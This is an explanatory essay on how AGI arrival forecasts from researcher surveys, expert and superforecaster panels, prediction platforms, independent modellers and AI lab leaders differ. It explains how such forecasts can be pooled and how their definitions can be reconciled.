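# Comparing and Combining AGI Forecasts from Researcher Surveys, Forecasting Platforms and AI Lab Leaders

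## Who forecasts AGI and what dates they give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of work. No exact definition is generally accepted, and forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. One forecast from October 2026 gives 2027. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey estimated that machines could take over every human occupation by 2116.

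AI Impacts' *FAQ* on survey methods points out that policy already relies on guesses about technology, because a government must guess what a technology will do when it decides whether to rush or regulate it. Guesses about AGI come from several groups. Researchers answer surveys, and standing panels mix experts with forecasters of proven skill. Websites collect predictions or trades from the public. Independent specialists build models, and the heads of AI companies make statements in interviews and essays. Most of them give, or could give, their forecasts as probabilities over years.

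### Probability curves, medians and quantiles

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2070. Plotting those points with years along the bottom and probability up the side, then joining them, gives a probability curve, which shows the chance that AGI has arrived by each year. The curve never falls. It need not reach 100%, because Ana may think there is some chance that AGI will never come.

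A quantile is the year in which the curve reaches a given height. Ana's 10% quantile is 2030 and her 80% quantile is 2070. Her 50% quantile, 2040, is her median date, the figure newspapers usually report. It means she thinks AGI is as likely to come after 2040 (or never) as before it, not that she expects it in that particular year.

A second forecaster, Ben, gives 10% by 2037, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2044. He has the same median as Ana, but a straight line between Ana's first two points puts her at 30% by 2035, while Ben is below 10%. The median doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone planning a programme that ends in 2035.

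A questioner can get points on a forecaster's curve by fixing the probability and asking for the year ("by what year is there a 50% chance?") or by fixing the year and asking for the probability ("what is the chance by 2040?"). Both methods should give the same curve, but in practice people's answers shift with the wording.

A median date also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. A group median of 2045 could come from a thousand people who all say roughly 2045, or from two equal camps that say 2030 and 2060. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, proposes several changes to how analysts report the AI Impacts survey. It most confidently recommends showing the range of individual responses beside the headline figure.

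### Researchers who answer surveys

The largest and longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

AI Impacts chooses whom to invite by where they have published. For the 2023 round, it wrote to every author it could reach from five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), about 20,000 people. Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid especially attracting or deterring people with strong views on AI risk. AI Impacts also sent reminders and paid respondents around $50 each.

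About 15% of those invited took part in 2023. AI Impacts cites an analysis of other surveys that predicts a response rate of about 10% for an invitation list of this size, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The response rate matters less than whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. AI Impacts looked up demographic details of people who had not replied, and the one relevant gap it reports would have the opposite effect on dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner, so correcting for this gap would make the dates somewhat earlier. Demographic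 details can't show whether optimists of every background reply more often.

ESPAI asks about two main milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that half the participants, chosen at random, gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of the 1,714 answers and averaged the curves.

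In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. The 50% dates in the 2022 survey were later, 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL, even though the questions were nearly identical (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). AI Impacts' title for the 2024 results ends "sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers now give earlier dates than they did in 2023.

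Respondents are paid the same whether or not their forecasts are accurate, most will never see their forecasts scored, and they are not professional forecasters. AI Impacts asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates. The survey's strength is that it reaches thousands of people with first-hand knowledge of the technology, including many who would never volunteer an opinion about AGI.

### A standing panel of experts and superforecasters

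The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to the same panel every month, whereas ESPAI draws a new sample for each round. LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the general public and superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, explains that LEAP was set up because little earlier work had systematically mapped what these groups believe about AI and why.

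A standing panel can track how the same people's views change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale running up to events as momentous as the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in an ESPAI median, by contrast, may partly reflect a different set of respondents.

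The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the spring 2026 round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May and also included a question about AGI. The institute defined AGI, in short, as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, experts put the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

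In the same round, the institute asked when an AI model would reach a nearer milestone, succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups answered the same question in the same weeks, so the nine-year spread comes from who answered rather than from wording or timing.

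Superforecasters, unlike ESPAI respondents, have a reputation for accuracy to protect. That pressure is weak for AGI forecasts, because they may get no feedback for twenty years on a question about an event in the 2040s. Nobody, including experts, has a track record on AGI itself, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats as the most important limit on expert surveys.

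### Forecasting platforms

Anyone with an account can take part in a forecasting platform, so the crowd consists of people who like forecasting or trading and care about the question. On Metaculus, users state probabilities or draw a probability curve over possible dates, and the site publishes a crowd median. Manifold users trade with play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket users trade with real money.

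Prediction market prices can be used to estimate a median date for AGI. If a contract pays one dollar if AGI arrives before 2031 and nothing otherwise, a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. Estimating the median takes contracts with different deadlines. If the contract for "before 2035" trades at 60 cents, the probability reaches 50% about halfway between the two deadlines, around the start of 2033.

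Forecasting platforms reward accuracy more directly than surveys do. A Metaculus user earns a public score, and a Kalshi trader makes or loses money. Both rewards depend on how the question is resolved, meaning which answer is judged correct under its stated rules. Question writers therefore have to choose an event that can be checked, such as a company announcement or an AI passing a particular test, and that event may differ from what most people mean by AGI. The incentive is also weaker for distant dates. A trader who buys a contract on 2040 may have to tie up money for years, so fewer people bother to correct a wrong price on it than on a contract for next month's election.

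### Independent specialists

A few small teams outside the AI companies forecast AI professionally. The AI Futures Project, whose members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes updated dates. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

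The team derives its dates from an explicit model that readers can inspect and dispute, unlike a survey respondent's hunch. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in software efficiency, and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder would require. The original version based that estimate on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can handle. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede two large weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend in task length will speed up, which can produce vastly different dates.

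The team's preferred replacement uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the uplift, since an uplift of one means no speed-up, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. For example, with invented numbers, an uplift of 1.5 leaves 0.5 after the subtraction, and three doublings bring that to 4, which is an uplift of 5. At eight months per doubling, that would take two years. The forecast depends on the present uplift, the doubling time and the level chosen for an Automated Coder, all of which are uncertain. Using the new methods, the team gave slightly earlier dates in August 2026 than it had before.

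Other independent forecasts come with no model. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, which ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether the prediction can be scored, objects that Benaich gave no definition with it. Benaich publicly grades the previous year's predictions every autumn, so his reputation is at stake, but without a definition the grader will have to decide afterwards what the prediction meant.

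### Insiders

Insiders are the leaders and employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No one surveys a sample of them. Chief executives give dates in interviews, essays or conversations with investors, when they choose to.

AI lab leaders see unreleased models and internal results months before the public does, an advantage no other group of forecasters has. They also have more reason than anyone else to skew their forecasts, because an early date can help a company raise money, recruit staff and make its work look urgent to governments. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a forecast comes from the evidence and how much from the incentive.

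Company leaders' recent record is a reason not to dismiss their statements as salesmanship. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Company leaders mostly overestimated progress, but only slightly, while superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. The comparison covers developments over months, and people who forecast well at that range may not do so for AGI.

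Insiders' statements are also hard to interpret because company heads tend to speak of what could happen "as early as" some year or "within a few years", usually without giving a probability. Such a phrase might describe the speaker's 10% quantile or their median, which can be decades apart.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the dates that forecasters gave for a named milestone at a known time. It leaves out company heads because they seldom give a median. It also leaves out forecasting platforms because their figures change whenever someone forecasts or trades. A platform's figure is useful only when freshly checked and dated.

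| Source | When asked or published | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | October 2023 | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (median) |
| AI Impacts, researchers | October 2023 | FAOL: machines could take over every occupation | 2116 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
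| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, as Lee reports | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 2028 |
| Nathan Benaich, as Lee reports | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 (no probability) |

The dates in the last column refer to different milestones, so they don't show that specialists expect AGI almost at once while researchers expect it in the middle of the century or later. The two ESPAI medians come from the same survey in the same month, but they are 69 years apart because one question covered every task, the other covered every occupation, and the two were asked in different ways. That gap is larger than the one between Kokotajlo and the LEAP experts. Kokotajlo's date concerns coding at a single company, a much narrower milestone than one covering most kinds of work.

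Rows with similar dates may agree only by coincidence. ESPAI researchers gave 2047 and LEAP experts gave 2050, but LEAP's milestone excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person, so on those counts it should arrive sooner. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, and ESPAI's median for HLMI had moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023 alone. LEAP's 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and including the 20% chance that it does not would make the median later.

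Forecasts can also disagree less than their dates suggest. Benaich's 2027 is twenty years earlier than the researchers' 2047, but in 2023 the researchers also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Benaich's prediction doesn't define AGI or give a probability, so we can't tell how far it differs from theirs.

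## What published reviews and dashboards do, and leave out

Three published reviews cover many of the same AGI forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published one in 2023. The careers charity 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* in 2025, and the policy institute RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* in 2026. Of the three, only Epoch AI's review combines the forecasts into pooled dates. Several websites also track forecasts continuously.

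All three reviews came out before the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in spring 2026, so none of them includes the panel's median dates of 2050 and 2047.

### Ten forecasts, weighted and pooled

Epoch AI collected ten forecasts of AGI or of "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Five came from explicit models and five from the judgements of people or groups.

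Two of the models received most of the attention. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system from biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution performed to produce the brain. The estimates run from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations. The model then extends trends in computing costs, software efficiency and spending to estimate when someone could afford that much computation. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model uses almost no information about the technology itself. It treats AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. Laplace's rule of succession, the simplest formula of this kind, gives a chance of 1/(n+2) after n failures. That implies a one-in-two chance on the first attempt, which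 is far too high for AGI, so Davidson used a lower starting probability.

Of the other three models, one counts the major insights AI still needs, one estimates when people could simulate a whole human brain, and one is based on how often the world economy has shifted to a faster mode of growth.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (model) | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
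| Semi-informative priors (model) | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Shifts in economic growth (model) | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of insights (model) | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation (model) | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Five models pooled** | 27% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety (judgement) | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 (judgement) | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra's own view (judgement) | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
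| Holden Karnofsky's own view (judgement) | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| ESPAI, 2022 (judgement) | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Five judgements pooled** | 57% | 2045 | |

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Karnofsky, who wrote at length about transformative AI, was then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and how likely the forecaster behind each judgement was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI scaled the ratings to sum to one within each group, then averaged them across the staff to get the weights. The weights therefore measure the staff's trust in each source and were not calculated from past accuracy.

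The staff disagreed widely, giving biological anchors weights from 0.14 to 0.83. When the five models are combined using all the weights of the person who chose 0.14, the chance by 2100 is about 33%, so the median falls after 2100. Using the weights of the person who chose 0.83 raises the chance to nearly 70% and moves the median to well before 2100.

Epoch AI pooled the models and the judgement-based forecasts by different rules. It combined the models with a weighted average of their probabilities, reasoning that each model starts from different assumptions and that its weight can represent the chance that those assumptions are true. It used the geometric mean of odds for the judgements, because each already reflects everything the forecaster knows. This means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), raising the odds to the power of the source's weight, multiplying the results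 and converting back to a probability. For 2050 this gives 57%. A plain weighted average gives the same figure because the five judgements are close together. Epoch AI warns that the models' pooled dates are much more fragile. They depend heavily on the weights and even more on the pooling rule, because the models' dates differ by centuries.

Epoch AI did not adjust for differences in definitions, and tells readers to treat the totals with extra caution for that reason. The brain emulation model forecasts a technology that would be one route to AGI, rather than AGI itself.

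Some of the figures are also Epoch AI's own estimates. Where a forecaster had given only a few points, Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them and read the missing values from it. Karnofsky had given a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted the curve to the last two points and ignored the first, which gave 24% by 2030. Epoch AI flags this problem in the review, but anyone who copies the table without the note will wrongly attribute the 24% to Karnofsky.

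Epoch AI's review included only forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and converted easily into probabilities. This excluded Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast early dates. The review also includes no company leaders. Its judgements date from 2022 and come from a fairly small group of people.

### Five groups and the year each reaches 25%

80,000 Hours compares groups of forecasters and leaves out models. It gives the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI. This helps readers who want to know how soon AGI is a serious possibility, and it avoids distant medians, which shift by decades with small changes in probability. The groups include superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 project in which forecasters and experts debated long-term risks.

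| Group | Forecast made | 25% chance by | Milestone, as the review lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | about 2032 | Every task better than humans |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 | Four-part test including robotics |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | Same as Metaculus |

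The review lists each group's strengths and weaknesses but does not weight the groups. Researchers, for example, understand the technology but gave inconsistent answers. In 2023 they put a 25% chance on machines doing every task by the early 2030s and a 5% chance on AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033, although the first milestone includes the second. The XPT superforecasters had good records on politics, but they answered before ChatGPT was released, and some of their forecasts about computing power have already proved wrong.

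Todd then combines the forecasts by judgement, giving some weight to every group, and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts doubt it. Todd argues that this is enough to act on. If 30% of experts said an aeroplane would explode and 70% said it wouldn't, nobody would treat their disagreement as a reason to board. The comparison supports taking early dates seriously, but it doesn't help to choose between a probability of 10% and one of 40%, and a government deciding how much to spend would need to know which is closer.

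The 2026 entry for company leaders is the weakest in the table. The review's text says they expect AGI in two to five years, or 2027 to 2030 counting from January 2025. The review doesn't explain how it got a 25% chance by 2026 from that range.

The Samotsvety entry has a different problem. 80,000 Hours says the team used the same definition as Metaculus, which includes robotic manipulation. But the team's actual question, as quoted by Epoch AI, was when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a human competitor who is in the top 5% and can consult experts. This test doesn't involve robotics, so the team was forecasting a different event from the Metaculus crowd in the row above.

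The figure reported for a team's forecast can depend on who processed it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an earlier comparison, lists Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast as a 31% chance by 2030, while Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours both give 28%. Both figures come from the same members' forecasts, combined differently. Samotsvety used its own method, whereas Atkinson, who updated Epoch AI's review, fitted a gamma curve to each member's forecast and then pooled the curves. The three-point gap makes little practical difference here, but a reader who found both figures might take them for two separate forecasts.

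### A review that declines to give a date

RAND covers the widest range of methods: surveys, platforms, trend extrapolation, technology companies' investment and models based on computing power. It reports dates for several of these methods but doesn't convert the dates to a common scale or endorse any method.

Its researchers do not weight the sources because they conclude that there is "no empirical basis" for weighting one kind of expertise against the other. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there are no resolved AGI forecasts to show which skill matters more. Epoch AI lacked the same evidence and used its staff's opinions instead. Later work, including Todd's own scoring in October 2026, has tested some of these groups on shorter-term questions.

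RAND rates how robust different kinds of evidence are. It gives "high" to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general movement towards earlier dates, and "low" to specific predicted years. The rating measures whether a signal is consistent and independent, not whether it predicts AGI accurately. For instance, companies may be spending consistently because they share a mistaken belief.

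The RAND researchers describe three outlooks that produce different dates, rather than averaging the forecasts. "Scaling maximalists" think larger versions of current systems will reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas and expect it in the 2030s, the 2050s or later, depending on how large those ideas must be. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the technology but expect the economy to change slowly. RAND advises preparing for several of these futures and setting triggers for changing plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks.

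This approach works better than a pooled date when forecasters are dating different events. RAND separates the first existence of a capability, its use in widely sold products and its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, and averaging their dates would be meaningless. But an official judging whether a ten-year programme will finish in time still needs a probability, which the outlooks don't provide.

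The RAND report also confuses two definitions of high-level machine intelligence. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom defined it as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. ESPAI uses the same name for a much harder milestone that covers every task. RAND's summary describes ESPAI's milestone correctly, but its discussion of wording effects attaches the older definition to ESPAI's results. The researchers disclose that language models wrote most of the prose and that they had to correct conflated concepts in the drafts, although this error remained.

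RAND and 80,000 Hours disagree about which way platform forecasts are skewed. RAND argues that platform dates are probably too early, because platforms have to use checkable events, which are narrower than AGI. 80,000 Hours agrees that the Metaculus test leaves out important abilities, such as working independently on long projects and having new scientific insights, but adds that the robotics requirement makes the test harder in another way, since robots lag behind software. If both points hold, it isn't clear whether to move the Metaculus date later or earlier.

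### Live dashboards

A dashboard avoids the main weakness of a published review, which starts to go out of date the day it appears. However, it relies mostly on forecasting platforms, because only they supply a constant stream of numbers.

The main example is the AGI timelines dashboard run by Goodheart Labs. It merges forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one median date, which was 2031 at one point in 2026.

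The platforms supply different kinds of numbers. A Metaculus date forecast is a probability curve, and Manifold's markets on individual years together form one. A Kalshi contract with a single deadline gives only one point on the curve, so unless there are contracts with other deadlines, anyone combining the forecasts has to assume the rest of its shape.

The questions also describe different events. One of the dashboard's inputs is a Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which sets a lower bar than Metaculus's main AGI question and its four conditions. In July 2026 the median forecast for the weaker system was 3 September 2027. The median for the main question was 2033 in February 2026. The average of those two dates falls in 2030, which isn't a forecast of either event. By then forecasters expect the weaker system to have existed for more than two years, and they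 give the stronger one less than an even chance of existing.

Averages of this kind can also jump even when no forecaster has changed their mind. Suppose a dashboard averaged only those two questions, and the weaker system arrived in 2027. If the dashboard then dropped the settled question, its date for AGI would move from 2030 to 2033, even though AI had just passed a milestone.

A single date also leaves out the shape of the forecast. In February 2025 *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of platform questions, found that Metaculus and Manifold roughly agreed, although Metaculus gave a lower chance of AGI that year. Manifold's curve rose quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. The author suggested that if AGI hasn't come by then, it is probably harder than expected, and governments will have had time to slow it down.

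Another kind of tracker follows predictions instead of dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records prominent public claims about AI and marks each as a hit or a miss. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven claims. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth correctly predicted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site is a useful record of what people said, but it deliberately picks the most prominent claims, which are often the boldest, so its 20% success rate shows little about forecasters in general.

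### Checks before relying on a compilation

A forecast may be much older than the compilation that cites it, so readers need to know when each forecast was made. 80,000 Hours updated its text in February 2026 to say that Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, but its summary table still shows the January 2025 figure, 2027. RAND describes Kokotajlo's forecast moving from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because the length of task that newer models could handle was doubling faster than the team had estimated. It is better to print a date beside every figure, as *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* does. *We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes that each forecaster also keep a public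 file recording every change and the reason for it.

An old forecast needs correcting for the time that has passed without the milestone. Epoch AI's version of the Samotsvety forecast gives a 10% chance by 2024 and 28% by 2030. Once 2024 has passed without the milestone, dividing the 18 points between those dates by the remaining 90 lowers the chance by 2030 to 20%. This correction ignores any news since the forecast, which may have led forecasters to raise their estimates, so an updated forecast is better than a corrected old one.

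A compilation should show each definition next to its date. Lee does this in a small table of three forecasts, which lists the definition for the *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027" as "none". The wording can be very specific. One XPT question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so the forecasts are about his judgement as well as about AI. Superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that he would do so by 2050.

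Reviews and dashboards can count the same forecasters twice, which is hard to spot. Epoch AI's two most heavily weighted judgements, which together carry 63% of the weight, come from overlapping communities, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their Metaculus results. Eli Lifland was a leader of Samotsvety and now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, so a table listing both includes Lifland's views twice. RAND treats the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods, but one of its sources for the shift is Todd's review, which drew on Metaculus and ESPAI. RAND itself cautions that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and may make the same errors. Checking where two sources got their numbers helps show whether they are separate confirmation.

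Remarks by company leaders need the most care. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which is the early end of a range. A compilation that puts 2026 in the same column as LEAP's median of 2050 makes the disagreement look larger than the evidence shows. It should label each date as a median, an earliest date or a guess with no probability attached.

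## Putting different definitions of AGI on one footing

To compare forecasts of different events, an analyst needs the exact definition behind each date and a way to convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of the other. The conversion is often rough, and sometimes nobody has the evidence to make it.

### What each source forecasts

Metaculus's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) uses four tests that need no robot: passing for a person in conversation, resolving ambiguous sentences, doing well on a school mathematics exam and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

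Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules of Metaculus's main question. A single system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as an AI, build a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90% on a broad exam of expert knowledge, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. The question can also be settled without a full demonstration, by a credible statement from the developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

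*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the full wording of ESPAI's two milestones, HLMI for every task and FAOL for every occupation. The survey told respondents, for both milestones, to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Either milestone could therefore arrive while most people still have jobs. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment can't explain FAOL's late date unless respondents ignored the instructions.

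Besides meeting conditions on cost and commercial availability, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation to count as AGI under LEAP's definition. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead requires the AI to exceed "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Using the footnote's definition would attach the panel's dates to a harder milestone.

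The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones. The superhuman AI researcher comes after the Automated Coder and does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and colleagues define AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

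Even one team's dates can be hard to compare over time. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. In April 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030. The project describes the superhuman coder as somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder, so Lifland was giving about the same date for an easier milestone.

The AI companies' own descriptions are the loosest. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic has described systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. None of these descriptions comes with a test. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to make Anthropic's prediction more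 precise before it could estimate the probability, which it put at about 6%.

| Milestone | Physical work? | Cost limit | On sale or in use? | Who decides it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | No | None | No | Platform |
| General AI | Yes, one assembly task | None | No | Demonstration, developers' statement or committee |
| HLMI | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | Nobody |
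| FAOL | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | Nobody |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Five times human cost | On sale | Majority of the panel |
| Automated Coder | No | None stated | In use at one company | Nobody |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | Cheap enough for many copies | No | Nobody |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No | None stated | No | Nobody |
| OpenAI's AGI | Unclear | None stated | No | Nobody named |

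Forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption for their HLMI forecasts, but not for their FAOL forecasts. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based its forecast dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Metaculus users have to allow for wars, laws and recessions.

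An analyst can turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one by adding the case it leaves out. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if technology alone sets the pace. Suppose an analyst sees a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by that date if the slowdown happens. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. The 25% and 20% are guesses, so the analyst should report them beside the result.

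### Forecasts of what a panel will say

For LEAP's AGI forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether and when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute can score the forecasts by counting its panelists' answers, even if people never settle whether AGI exists.

LEAP's first round, in summer 2025, included this type of question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists.

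Critics objected that a share of a panel is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90 out of 100 colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 out of 100 if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. The institute scored forecasts by squared error, which makes 36% the best answer. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. The same belief can therefore produce an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how the panelist reads the question and how the institute scores the answer.

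At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. Critics also pointed out that panelists had only three scenarios, and that even the slow one had AI handling about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected less progress than that still had to count their view as "slow".

The institute defended the design, saying that it allows scoring and separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that person expects others to say, and that its main findings rested on several questions. But it accepted the criticism of its wording, and by early December 2025 it had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It is still unclear which question each panelist had in mind, so the 23% is weak evidence about the chance of rapid progress.

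The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion because the institute asked how likely it is that a majority will agree, not how many will agree. The dates still depend on how quickly panelists recognise AGI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks most colleagues will need three years to accept it should answer 2048. The published median therefore reflects both the arrival of AGI and the delay in recognising it, so 2050 is best labelled as the median forecast for when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100.

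### Using logical order

If any AI that reaches milestone B must also have reached milestone A, B can't arrive before A. For every year t, the probability F_B(t) that B has arrived is therefore no higher than the probability F_A(t) that A has, so B's median date is the same as A's or later.

This rule can only put limits on dates. HLMI covers every task, physical or not, at a lower cost than people, so on most readings it includes the skill and price that LEAP requires. Researchers who expect HLMI by 2047 should expect an AI that meets those two requirements by then or sooner, but the rule doesn't show how much sooner. It also doesn't cover the other parts of LEAP's definition. A company could take years to put such a system on sale, and the panel could take longer to agree.

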